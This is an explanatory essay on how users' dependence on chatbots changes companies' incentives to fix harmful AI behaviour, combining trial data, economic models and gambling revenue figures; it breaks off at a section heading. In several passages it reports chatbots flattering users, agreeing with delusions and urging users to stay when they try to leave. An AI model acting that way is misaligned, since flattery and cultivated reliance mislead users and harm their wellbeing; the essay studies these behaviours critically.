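# How Users' Dependence Changes a Company's Incentives to Fix Harmful AI Behavior

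## Dependence, harmful behavior and what a fix is

Some products harm some of their users, sometimes through the same feature that keeps people coming back. A company that removes such a feature may lose usage and revenue. If it keeps the feature, it may face lawsuits, bad press and, with AI products, large computing bills for its heaviest users. Gambling and social media companies have faced this choice for years. Makers of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT now face it too, because some of their hundreds of millions of users have come to rely on a chatbot for companionship, advice or work.

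A *harmful behavior* is something a model or product regularly does that leaves some users worse off, such as agreeing with a user's delusion. A *fix* is any change that removes or reduces a harmful behavior. *Dependence* is a state in which a user would find it difficult or painful to stop using a product, regardless of its current quality. Unlike satisfied customers, who use a product because it is good and leave when it stops being good, dependent users may stay after it gets worse, or may want to use it less but fail to cut down. Their presence can therefore change how much a fix costs the company.

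### How companies set and change a chatbot's behavior

A chatbot's underlying model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. Developers then train it to give the kind of answers they want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which the developer collects people's preferences among answers, trains a second model to predict those preferences, and rewards the chatbot for answers the second model scores highly. Many developers now add training examples built from a written statement of how the model should behave. Human approval still plays a central part in training, and rewarding it can lead to *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of truth or users' interests.

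Companies can also steer a finished model without retraining it. One way is through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the conversation. For the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one prompt to give ChatGPT's voice mode a professional tone and another to give it an emotionally engaging one. Memory, the stored record of a user's earlier chats, also shapes answers. The rest of the product includes voices, notifications, message limits, and the software that decides which of several models replies.

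A fix can act at any of these points. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes several fixes that the company combined. It retrained its default model with help from more than 170 clinicians, sent sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI estimated that the retrained model gave about 80 percent fewer answers that broke the company's guidelines on emotional reliance. That figure is rough, because OpenAI wrote the guidelines itself and the clinicians who graded answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

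Other fixes include restoring an earlier version of a model (a rollback), capping usage, and retiring a model. A cap affects only heavy users, while retirement takes away a model that a few people may love. Companies check for such reactions. When OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT notice a risk that becomes clear only over time, it found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries.

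*Engagement* is how much people use a product, measured in time, messages or sessions. *Retention* is the share of users who return after a day, a week or a month. In an *A/B test*, a company gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what they do. In the voice trial, for example, participants randomly assigned to text chat spent 4.35 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.56 minutes for the professional voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. A company that judged the versions by minutes alone would release the engaging voice.

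However, the time people spend on a product doesn't show why they keep using it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the longer people have had ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the broader the range of tasks they use it for. This pattern would appear if the product kept improving or if people found it increasingly hard to stop using.

### Four kinds of dependence

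Economists start from *habit*, meaning that past use makes future use more likely. Habit can be harmless, as when someone who has learned to cook cooks more often and is glad of it. It becomes harmful when people also have a self-control problem, meaning they use more today than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, treat this combination as addiction. When people lapse and use more today, they also want to use more tomorrow.

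*Attachment* is an emotional bond with a chatbot, a persona or a particular model. It is most familiar from *companion chatbots*, which people use mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) offers criteria that an observer can check: the relationship outlasts the novelty of the first few weeks, the person seeks contact voluntarily, an actual interruption distresses them, and they say that the relationship matters. Continued use of a phone or other device that the person needs for something else does not count as seeking contact.

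Some evidence suggests that attachment differs in kind from strong liking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews a survey that asked users of Replika, a companion app, how they would feel about losing their AI companion, and about losing a favorite app, brand, car or game character. They expected about the same disappointment in each case, but they expected to mourn the companion more than any other technology. Only a beloved pet ranked higher for mourning. However, the survey measured predicted grief, and people can misjudge how much they will grieve.

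A *switching cost* is what a user loses in money, time, data or skill by moving to a rival. *Lock-in* occurs when switching costs keep users with a product they would otherwise leave. With chatbots, lock-in can be hard to separate from attachment, since the data a user would lose may be the history of a relationship. In 2025, Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose their chats and "the love that we shared" (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*).

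The remaining kind is *lost skill*. A person who hands a task to a machine for long enough may no longer be able to do it alone. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating every such loss as damage, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only when they needed it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. Lost skill makes the user depend on a type of tool more than on one company's version of it, since a person who cannot write a letter without a chatbot can still choose among chatbots.

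### Telling dependence from satisfaction

Two questions help sort these cases. The first is whether users deciding in advance would choose to use the product less. A yes suggests a self-control problem. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones in this way in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on their earlier experiment. People use an addictive feature in the moment, but would rather not have it if they could decide beforehand.

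The other question is whether the user would stay if they could switch to an equal rival with no fee, no lost data and nothing to relearn. A satisfied user has no reason to stay and will leave after a small disappointment. Someone who keeps using a worse product today but would leave under those terms is locked in. Someone who would stay even then is probably attached, because the rival is not the same companion. Neither question identifies lost skill, so one also has to ask whether the user could manage without any such product.

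A programmer might work with an AI coding assistant all day and have no wish to use it less. She might well switch to a rival if she could transfer her settings and projects without effort. So far she is a satisfied user with some switching costs. After several years she may also be unable to do her job without any assistant, and usage data would not show it. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that an exchange might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 40 percent of the conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1 percent of those showed a moderate or severe risk of such distortion. But the study measured what happens to a person in a conversation, not what the person can still do unaided, so the low rate is weak evidence about whether programmers are losing skill.

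A lonely person who uses a companion chatbot is harder to classify. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed people for a week and found that they felt less lonely after each daily session. On four of the seven days they were also clearly less lonely than a comparison group, although loneliness fell in that group as well. Someone who gets this relief may want just as much of it when he decides in advance. He may also refuse a free, equally good rival. He is then attached but has no self-control problem, and whether the attachment harms him depends on other things, such as whether he stops seeing friends.

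The gambler is nearly his opposite. Psychiatric manuals recognize gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) describes such addictions as persistent engagement despite bad consequences and with weakened control. Many people in this state would choose to bet less if they could decide in advance. They depend on the activity rather than the app, so they may feel nothing for the app and will take the same odds elsewhere.

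Heavy use of a product, or pain at losing it, does not by itself show that the product is harmful. A patient who needs a medicine would suffer if she stopped taking it, but she stays on it because it works. She would not choose in advance to take a smaller dose, she would gladly take an identical pill from another maker, and she would want a different drug if this one stopped working. If the drug causes withdrawal, she also has a different kind of reason to keep taking it.

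### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

When people answer the advance-choice question by just ticking a box, the answer commits them to nothing. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a study in which the answers had consequences. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads, and the participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

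To test for habit, the economists spent three weeks paying a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Allcott and colleagues report in the working-paper version that after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. If people had been responding only to the money, use should have gone straight back up.

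To detect self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits that took effect the next day and that most could not immediately override. Participants were not paid to use the limits, but 78 percent set ones that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. People with no self-control problem have little reason to pay for a restriction on themselves, yet participants would give up $4.20 on average for three more weeks with the tool.

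The well-known result that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use comes from putting these measurements into a model. In the model, the pleasure of using an app depends on current use and on a stock of past use. Each day's use adds to the stock, which fades at a constant rate. If self-control problems vanished, use would drop at once by about 22 minutes a day, which is the effect of the limits. Lower use would then shrink the stock and weaken the next day's desire, so use would keep falling until it settled 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent, below where it began.

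That number depends on several assumptions, including a straight-line relation between price and use. The economists also assumed that the limits removed self-control problems entirely, which probably makes the estimate too low, since any remaining problems would raise it. The participants were volunteers, and the estimate rose when the economists reweighted the sample to look more like the American population. The early pandemic increased screen time but had no clear effect on the size of self-control problems. The surveys helped people set limits that matched their own ideal, and the economists expect that the tool alone would have reduced use by less. All the participants were adults, and short-form video has spread widely since 2020, so the figure may not hold for teenagers or for today's apps.

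The effect also varies widely around the 31 percent average. In the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. People who overuse the product still get value from it. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at roughly $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the value users get from a single platform run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. A fix aimed at the overuse could in principle preserve most of that value.

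### Measuring reliance on chatbots

OpenAI had not studied its users' emotional attachment before late 2024, according to The New York Times. It then worked with the MIT Media Lab on a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to use text, a professional voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. Questionnaires covered loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence. The researchers scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5 by asking participants about distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it.

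Emotional dependence was low near the start, averaging 1.45 after the first week. People who spent more time per day with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. This is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the version of ChatGPT and the topic, but participants chose how long to chat beyond five minutes. Someone having a bad month may both feel lonelier and chat longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show ChatGPT's average effect on people.

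Its randomized comparisons suggest that engagement is not a reliable stand-in for dependence. People spent the most time with the engaging voice, but at equal time spent, those who used it reported less emotional dependence than those who typed. The voices' advantage over typing shrank as daily use rose.

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), studied ordinary customers by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collecting 4,076 survey replies. Most of the sampled users talked to ChatGPT in a neutral or task-oriented way. A small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, and averages over all users would hide this group.

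A later trial by researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute came closer to isolating the model's effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of an open model to make it warmer or colder by set amounts. They had 2,028 British adults talk with one version every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions.

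Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they call a separation of "wanting" from "liking". One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one. Because people may report feelings they think are expected, the researchers also measured behavior by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye. Of those who had talked to the AI for a month, 44 percent did so, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it once. Giving the model a memory of past chats made little difference to most outcomes, which is surprising because users often name memory as part of the bond.

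Neither trial paid people to stop or offered them a limit on future use, so neither gives a figure for chatbots comparable to the 31 percent.

The companies have the best data on how common reliance is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". Gizmodo calculated that this is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI added an important caveat. When something is this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people who are fine than people who are not, and small changes in method change the total considerably. The estimate could also miss people, since a user may neglect a job or a marriage for a chatbot and never mention it in the chat.

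The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's study of Claude, which covers one week of December 2025. Sharma and colleagues graded attachment and reliance in each conversation from none to severe, where severe reliance means the user cannot get through the day without the AI. The Decoder reports rates of one in 1,200 conversations for attachment and one in 2,500 for reliance. These rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's estimate, which counts users. A person who has forty conversations showing attachment in a week counts forty times in Anthropic's figure but once in OpenAI's.

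Emotional use is far more common than any of this. The Korean article *I Like You Better than People* (Kim Da-un, 2026) reports an American survey by The Washington Post and Elon University in which 27 percent of respondents said they take personal, emotional or social questions to chatbots. Half of those said the conversations make them feel better when they are stressed or upset, and most of them may simply be satisfied.

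### What users report about overuse

In forum posts, users describe how overuse feels and what sets it off, which the percentages don't show. Shen and colleagues analyzed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit communities in which people described their own use as addictive. They reported relapses and conflict with the rest of their lives, both standard signs in addiction research. Many said they were drawn in by getting exactly what they wanted with almost no effort, which the researchers call the "AI Genie" phenomenon.

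The researchers sorted the accounts into three types: *escapist roleplay*, in which people lose themselves in interactive fiction; *pseudosocial companion*, in which the chatbot stands in for a friend or partner; and *epistemic rabbit hole*, in which one question leads to another without end. The last type can involve no attachment, and a chatbot that gently recommends human company would do little to help. The researchers found that what helped people cut down varied by type. For instance, finding a substitute activity seemed to work better for the roleplayers.

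Teenagers' accounts mix the kinds of dependence together. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, drew 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. The posters described finding comfort and rehearsing difficult conversations, but also losing friends and having trouble at school. They felt guilt or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial. Subscriptions, memory limits and model changes also affected them, and Namvarpour and colleagues argue that these can turn an emotional bond into technical and economic dependence on the company. A language model inferred the posters' ages from mentions of parents, teachers and exams, and in a check on 1,000 posts it missed about a quarter of those it should have identified as written by teenagers.

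These self-reports cannot show how many users have a problem. Shen and colleagues searched for posts containing words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so their sample includes only people who already saw a problem and misses those who are content or have not noticed one. The posts also cannot establish cause, because loneliness may precede chatbot use as easily as follow it. Some critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful category, given how little evidence there is of lasting impairment. People also predict their own behavior poorly. In "Digital Addiction", participants in the control group kept underestimating how much they would use their apps over the next three weeks, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use.

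## How dependence enters a company's decision to fix

Whether a company fixes a harmful behavior depends partly on how many users it expects to lose if it does and how many if it doesn't. Dependence changes both numbers, and sometimes it reduces the number of users a company would lose by making the fix. A simple model separates these effects.

### The fix-or-keep model

Suppose a product has N users and the company earns V a year from each user it keeps, after the cost of serving them. If the company leaves the harmful behavior in place, a share qH of users leaves during the year. The company also expects to lose P through lawsuits, fines and damage to its reputation. P weights each possible loss by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $50 million counts as $5 million. If the company fixes the behavior, it spends C and a share qF of users leaves during the year.

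Keeping the behavior earns N × V × (1 − qH) − P. Fixing it earns N × V × (1 − qF) − C. Fixing is therefore the more profitable choice when

P > N × V × (qF − qH) + C

The right-hand side is a threshold equal to the cost of making the fix, plus any profit the company loses, or minus any it saves, because the fix changes how many users stay. If the threshold is negative, the fix pays for itself without any legal or public pressure.

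If a company has 1 million users, each worth $60 a year, every percentage point of users is worth $600,000 a year. A fix that costs $2 million then pays for itself only if it prevents at least 3.3 percent of all users from leaving. These four cases differ only in how users respond.

| Users | Leave if the behavior stays (qH) | Leave if the company fixes it (qF) | P must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
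| (a) Free to leave, dislike the behavior | 20% | 10% | −$4 million |
| (b) Locked in, dislike the behavior | 6% | 5% | $1.4 million |
| (c) Free to leave, come for the behavior | 5% | 15% | $8 million |
| (d) Locked in, come for the behavior | 2% | 5% | $3.8 million |

Case (a) is a hypothetical writing assistant that confidently states false facts. Its users dislike this and can easily switch to another product. Fixing the problem costs $2 million and keeps 100,000 users worth $6 million in total, so the company gains $4 million even if nobody sues.

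In case (b), the same people have stored years of projects in the assistant. They dislike the errors just as much, but few will move their work elsewhere to avoid them. The fix now keeps only 10,000 users, worth $600,000, so the company will pay for it only if it expects the fix to prevent at least $1.4 million in legal and reputational costs.

Case (c) could be a companion chatbot that flatters people and urges them to stay when they try to say goodbye. Many users came for this behavior, and fixing it drives away 100,000 of them, so the company loses $6 million in addition to the $2 million it spends on the fix. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) similarly argues that developers have little incentive to curb flattery because it encourages people to adopt a chatbot and keep using it.

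In case (d), users come to the companion for its flattery but also have a long shared history with it that no rival can import. Only 30,000 leave because of the fix, and the threshold drops to $3.8 million.

Lock-in raises the threshold for a fix by $5.4 million when users dislike the behavior and lowers it by $4.2 million when they come for it. Users who dislike the behavior stay anyway, so the company is penalized less for the harm. Users who miss the old behavior after a fix also stay, so fixing it costs less. Predicting what a company will do therefore requires knowing both that users are dependent and whether the harmful behavior is what keeps them.

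Users may be unhappy with the fix even when qF is low. One user whose post Namvarpour and colleagues studied could have recreated a chatbot character on another service but felt it would not be the same companion. Someone like that may stay through a change that hurts them, and the company's retention figures would not show the hurt.

The number of users also matters. With 10 million locked-in users who dislike the behavior, the same $2 million fix would save $6 million and pay for itself. With 10 million free users who come for the behavior, the threshold would rise from $8 million to $62 million, although P would probably rise too because more people would be harmed.

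The model leaves out several factors. It assumes every user is worth the same to the company, but in gambling a few heavy losers can bring in much of the revenue. V can even be negative for a chatbot user whose computing costs exceed what they pay, so the company gains when that user leaves. qF also depends on whether rivals still offer what the company has removed.

### Marginal customers and complaints

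Of the million locked-in users who dislike the writing assistant's errors, 50,000 leave whatever the company does and 940,000 stay whatever it does (assuming nobody leaves because of the fix). The fix therefore changes the company's revenue only through the remaining 10,000, who stay if the company makes it and leave otherwise. If the fix is worth $3 a year to each of the 940,000, together they gain about $2.8 million a year, more than the fix costs, but the company receives none of it. It could charge everyone more, but then it would lose users who don't care about the fix.

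Economists call customers "marginal" if they are close to leaving. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) describes a general market failure that arises because prices reflect how much marginal customers value quality, but not how much other customers do. At a given number of customers, a monopolist provides too little quality if the average customer values an improvement more than the marginal customer does, and too much if the average customer values it less.

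A company that responds to users who might leave can help or hurt its dependent users. If casual users dislike a clingy chatbot enough to leave, the company may fix it to keep them, which also protects dependent users. But if casual users never encounter the behavior because it appears only in very long conversations, their choices give the company no reason to act. An A/B test that compares retention has the same limitation, because its result reflects only users whose decision to stay depends on the version they got.

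Users can also complain. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how customers respond when a product gets worse, either by leaving (exit) or by complaining (voice). Customers who leave cost the company money without telling it what went wrong. Complaints identify the problem, but they take effort, and a company can ignore them if nobody is likely to leave. Loyalty delays exit, which gives complaints time to have an effect. Hirschman also noted that easy exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality may be the first to leave.

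Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, tested Hirschman's conjecture about competition and complaints on data from local telephone service. They found considerable support for it, though theory alone did not settle whether people would complain more or less as competition changed. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, formally modeled how customers' complaints can discipline a company for low quality. A company can therefore face pressure even when its users are locked in, because users who cannot easily leave have more reason to complain, and public complaints can raise P.

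When users depend on the harmful behavior itself, though, their complaints can discourage a fix. People who enjoy a chatbot's flattery don't complain about it, but they may complain loudly if the company removes it. In the model, that anger adds to the cost of fixing. The people most likely to object to the behavior may be a user's parents or spouse. They are not customers, so they have no subscription to cancel, and they influence the company through the press, regulators and courts.

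### How waiting can make a fix more expensive

The shares of users who leave can change. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, explain how use today can change what a person wants later. Like the model behind "Digital Addiction", the screen-time experiment, theirs includes a stock of past use that fades over time. In its simplest form, the stock, S, changes at the rate c − δS, where c is current consumption and δ is the fraction of the stock that fades per unit of time.

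Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. This requires past use to make an additional unit now more rewarding. If the good is harmful, that increase in reward must outweigh the growing future damage, which a rational user takes into account. Past use of a harmful good also reduces the satisfaction from a given amount, which is a form of tolerance, so a heavy user can enjoy the product less and still want more of it.

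If these effects are strong enough, the model has a tipping point. A person whose stock of past consumption is above it consumes more and more, while someone below it drifts toward stopping. A temporary shock can push a person above the tipping point. Becker and Murphy's examples are peer pressure in adolescence and the stress of fighting in Vietnam, which left some people addicted after the pressure had ended. A person who turns to a companion chatbot during a few months of grief could likewise stay dependent on it after the grief eases.

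The same fix may therefore cost the company more next year than today. Suppose that users initially have no taste for the flattery. Five percent leave whether it stays or goes, so the threshold is just the $2 million cost of the work. As the stock builds toward its long-run level, qF rises in proportion to it, from 5 to 15 percent. Suppose also that the stock decays by 15 percent a week, roughly the pace at which the after-effects of the payments faded in "Digital Addiction". The threshold is then about $4.9 million after four weeks and about $7.1 million after twelve, close to the $8 million of case (c). The proportional link between the stock and departures is an assumption, but any link in the same direction would make delay expensive.

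In Becker and Murphy's theory, a permanent change in the price of an addictive good has a small effect at first, and the effect grows as the stock of past consumption adjusts. Removing a rewarding feature should work similarly, so a two-week A/B test could understate how much use will eventually fall. The theory also predicts that people end strong addictions abruptly, so a partial fix might push some heavy users to quit altogether when the company expected them only to cut down.

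Evidence for this kind of stock in today's products covers very different time spans. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) fits a Becker-Murphy type of model to short-video data from 10,000 volunteers and, separately, from 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou. In both datasets, earlier viewing made further viewing more attractive. The attraction grew for about 5 to 7 minutes before fatigue set in, while shoppers on the retail site Taobao showed almost no such pattern. But the researchers measured the stock only within sessions, and they began a new session after any gap of more than an hour. They also inferred satisfaction from clicks and from how much of a video people watched. Their results therefore support reinforcement over minutes but do not show whether a taste builds up over months.

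For chatbots, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes a slower process. Because an AI is always available and friends are not, people who get used to its support may find human support increasingly demanding by comparison. The paper points to substantial shifts in preference among people who were not using companion apps and whose chatbot was not instructed to give emotional support. If returning to friends becomes harder, fewer users will leave for human company, which lowers qH. When a fix removes the support, users are more likely to look for another chatbot that still offers it, so qF may rise at the same time.

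In Becker and Murphy's model, the user makes the decision, and people who give little weight to the future are more prone to harmful addictions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser, such as an AI system, that can make a person rely on it more. Concern for the future has the opposite effect in this model, because cultivating reliance benefits the adviser only if it gives enough weight to the future. The paper deliberately assumes the worst case, in which reliance grows with the adviser's efforts to cultivate it and never with the quality of its advice. Together, the two models suggest that dependence is most likely when users give little weight to the future and the company gives it a lot.

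### Investing in users, then harvesting

A company that is willing to wait can profit later from users it wins today. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys how this works when switching is costly. Companies compete hard for new customers with low prices and introductory offers, then earn more from them once leaving has become expensive. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff".

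Customers may not lose overall, because companies that compete fiercely enough at the start may give back their later profits in advance as lower prices. However, Farrell and Klemperer think this usually works badly. Companies may spend the money on wasteful marketing instead, and low early prices mislead customers about how much to buy and when to switch. On balance, they judge that switching costs are more likely to raise prices than lower them.

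A chatbot company may offer a generous free service while it is growing, then put off expensive fixes once its users have much to lose by leaving, just as it might raise prices. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that a chatbot's memory of its user makes leaving harder. A person who leaves has to teach a new system their preferences, and if the old one holds years of confidences, leaving is also psychologically hard. The paper proposes that letting users take the record with them would make leaving easier, but it has not measured this effect.

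According to Farrell and Klemperer, a company that must charge everyone the same price compromises between exploiting its existing customers and attracting new ones. The more existing customers it has, the more it favors exploiting them. Chatbot companies often release the same model to old and new users, so they can face a similar compromise over fixing harmful behaviors.

The fix-or-keep model can also include potential users. In the earlier example of locked-in users who dislike the writing assistant's errors, P had to exceed $1.4 million for the fix to be worthwhile. If 200,000 other people are considering the product and the fix persuades an extra 15 percent of them to join, those 30,000 newcomers are worth $1.8 million, so the fix pays for itself. A company with few potential users left to win would not have this incentive. The effect reverses if the harmful behavior attracts newcomers,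 as flattery may.

### When heavier use brings in more money

So far, every user who stays has been worth $60. But a company that sells advertising earns less from a user who stays but spends less time. Suppose again that the free users dislike the behavior, but that those who stay spend more time online because of it, so that each is worth $60 with the behavior and $50 without it. If the company keeps the behavior, 800,000 users stay and bring in $48 million. If it fixes the behavior, 900,000 stay but bring in only $45 million, and the fix costs $2 million. P must now exceed $5 million, even though the fix halves the number of users who leave.

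*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models this trade-off. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is worth less to users overall but gives them a larger benefit from each extra minute, so they are less willing to join it but spend more time on it once they have joined. Users can see how addictive each platform is before joining, can join several, and have a limited amount of total time. They pay nothing, and each platform earns money in proportion to the time users spend on it.

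Whether competition helps users depends on how limited their time is. If users would spend all their available time even on a harmless service, a single platform gains nothing by making it addictive. With two platforms, each can gain by taking users' time from the other. So when time is scarce, competition makes services more addictive and leaves users worse off than a monopoly would. When users have plenty of time to spare, a monopolist makes its service so addictive that they are barely willing to join. Competition can then help, because users can refuse a bad platform and use the other.

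In an illustrative example, Ichihashi and Kim set a user's benefit from a platform at 1 − e^−(a−d), where a is time spent and d is addictiveness, and subtract 0.5 for each unit of time. With a time limit of 0.6 units, a monopolist chooses d = 0 and the user's net benefit is about 0.15. With two platforms and the same limit, each platform chooses d of about 0.07 and the user's net benefit from both together falls to about 0.11, roughly a quarter less.

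When users' time is scarce, extra addictiveness neither helps nor hurts a monopolist, so Ichihashi and Kim's result for that case depends on assuming that the monopolist does what is best for the user. They show that the assumption is unnecessary if making a service addictive costs something. In that case platforms may even earn more by agreeing to limit addictiveness, but a platform that cut back alone would lose some of its users' time to rivals. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives an example of this pressure, in which rivals' more addictive content makes a more addictive policy optimal for Instagram too.

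Ichihashi and Kim also consider a limit on total use, which they call a digital curfew. The right limit removes a monopolist's reason to make its service addictive. When platforms compete, a curfew can reduce addictiveness but not eliminate it, because platforms still compete for the time the curfew allows. Users in the model would not set such limits themselves, since one person's limit does not change how platforms design their services. Yet most people offered limits in "Digital Addiction" used them. They had self-control problems, which Ichihashi and Kim largely leave out, so a limit helped them regardless of how platforms designed their services.

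In this model, platforms that charge a flat fee, regardless of time spent, do not make their products addictive. Users are not always better off, because they can lose more to the fee than they would have lost to the addictive features. Still, a flat-fee chatbot company has less reason to keep people talking than one funded by advertising, especially when each message costs it money to answer.

### Far-sighted users and reputation

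Some economists would object that people can anticipate becoming dependent. They would avoid a product that will be hard to quit, or demand something in return, and the company would lose customers before it did much harm. Becker and Murphy offer evidence that people do respond to distant dangers. In 1975, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on the health effects of smoking, Americans smoked 34 percent fewer cigarettes per person. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, although the worst effects were decades away for them.

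The smoking evidence shows that information can change behavior even when a product is addictive. But the decline in smoking took more than a decade and followed a public health campaign, and many people kept smoking. Becker and Murphy acknowledge that those who continued may have been less far-sighted. If the same happens with a chatbot, careful users leave first. The remaining customers are increasingly people who want the harmful behavior or cannot give it up, which gives the company less reason to fix it.

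In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competing platforms make their services too addictive when time is scarce, even though users know exactly how addictive each platform is before they join. Real users have less foresight, and participants in "Digital Addiction" repeatedly underestimated their own future use.

Becker and Murphy's theory also implies that a fix can make users worse off. They accept that many addicts are unhappy but argue that these people would be even unhappier without the addictive good. If a lonely person has rationally chosen a flattering AI companion, taking the flattery away makes that person worse off. The argument is strongest for people who use as much as they would have chosen in advance, and weak for those who set limits on their own use.

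The other objection is that concern for reputation keeps sellers honest when they depend on repeat business. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) is the classic statement of this argument. A seller that earns a profit on each future sale will not cheat today if customers would notice and take their business elsewhere. This fits the free users who dislike the writing assistant's errors, since 20 percent of them leave if the company does nothing. It fits less well for locked-in users, who notice the errors but stay, and for people who enjoy flattery and do not see it as a defect.

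Concern for reputation can encourage flattery. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a user who does not know how reliable a chatbot is on a particular subject and a company that wants it to look as reliable as advertised. The company gets no direct reward when the chatbot agrees with the user. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by shifting some answers toward what the user already believes, because those answers are less likely to be checked. If users check all answers at the same rate, the company does best by exaggerating in the opposite direction. No pattern of checking makes truthful answers the most profitable choice.

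Cheng and Reshidi's result is theoretical and applies to answers that users can check. When a companion chatbot writes "I missed you", the user has no way to verify it, so protecting a reputation for accuracy gives the company no reason to remove such messages.

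## When the harmed users bring in the revenue: gambling apps

In the fix-or-keep model, every user is worth the same to the company. In gambling, a small group of customers supplies most of the revenue, and gambling harms some of them. A fix aimed at that group can cost the company much of its income even if nobody leaves.

### Revenue concentration

*Revenue concentration* is how much of a company's income comes from a small share of its customers. Suppose two betting apps each have 100,000 customers and earn £6 million a year from them. Each app harms 2,000 of its customers, and each company is considering a spending limit that would halve their losses. Every customer of the first app loses £60 a year, so the limit would cost that company £60,000 a year. The second app's harmed customers lose £1,500 each and supply half its income, so the same limit would cost £1.5 million a year. The second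 company would need 49,000 more ordinary customers, who lose about £31 each, to replace that money.

Retention figures would not show this difference, because all 100,000 people might keep opening the app after the limit came in. In the fix-or-keep model, expected legal and reputational costs must be £1.44 million higher for the second company to choose the fix than for the first, although both apps harm the same number of people.

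Real gambling companies look more like the second app. In *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, Forrest and McHale (2024) examined transactions from 139,152 British accounts in the year to June 2019. The seven operators in the data held 85.5 percent of the country's online betting market and 37.5 percent of its online gaming market, which covers slots, casino games and bingo. The 1 percent of customers who staked the most provided 37.4 percent of revenue, the top 20 percent provided 89.2 percent, and the bottom half provided about 0.5 percent. By comparison, an earlier marketing study of 339 American companies found that the top fifth of customers accounted for 67 percent of sales on average.

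These records show who spends the most but not who is harmed. Someone could enter the top 20 percent by staking £1,389 over the year and might lose only about £100. The top 1 percent each staked more than £70,000 and typically lost a few thousand pounds, which some people can afford.

### How much comes from people with gambling problems

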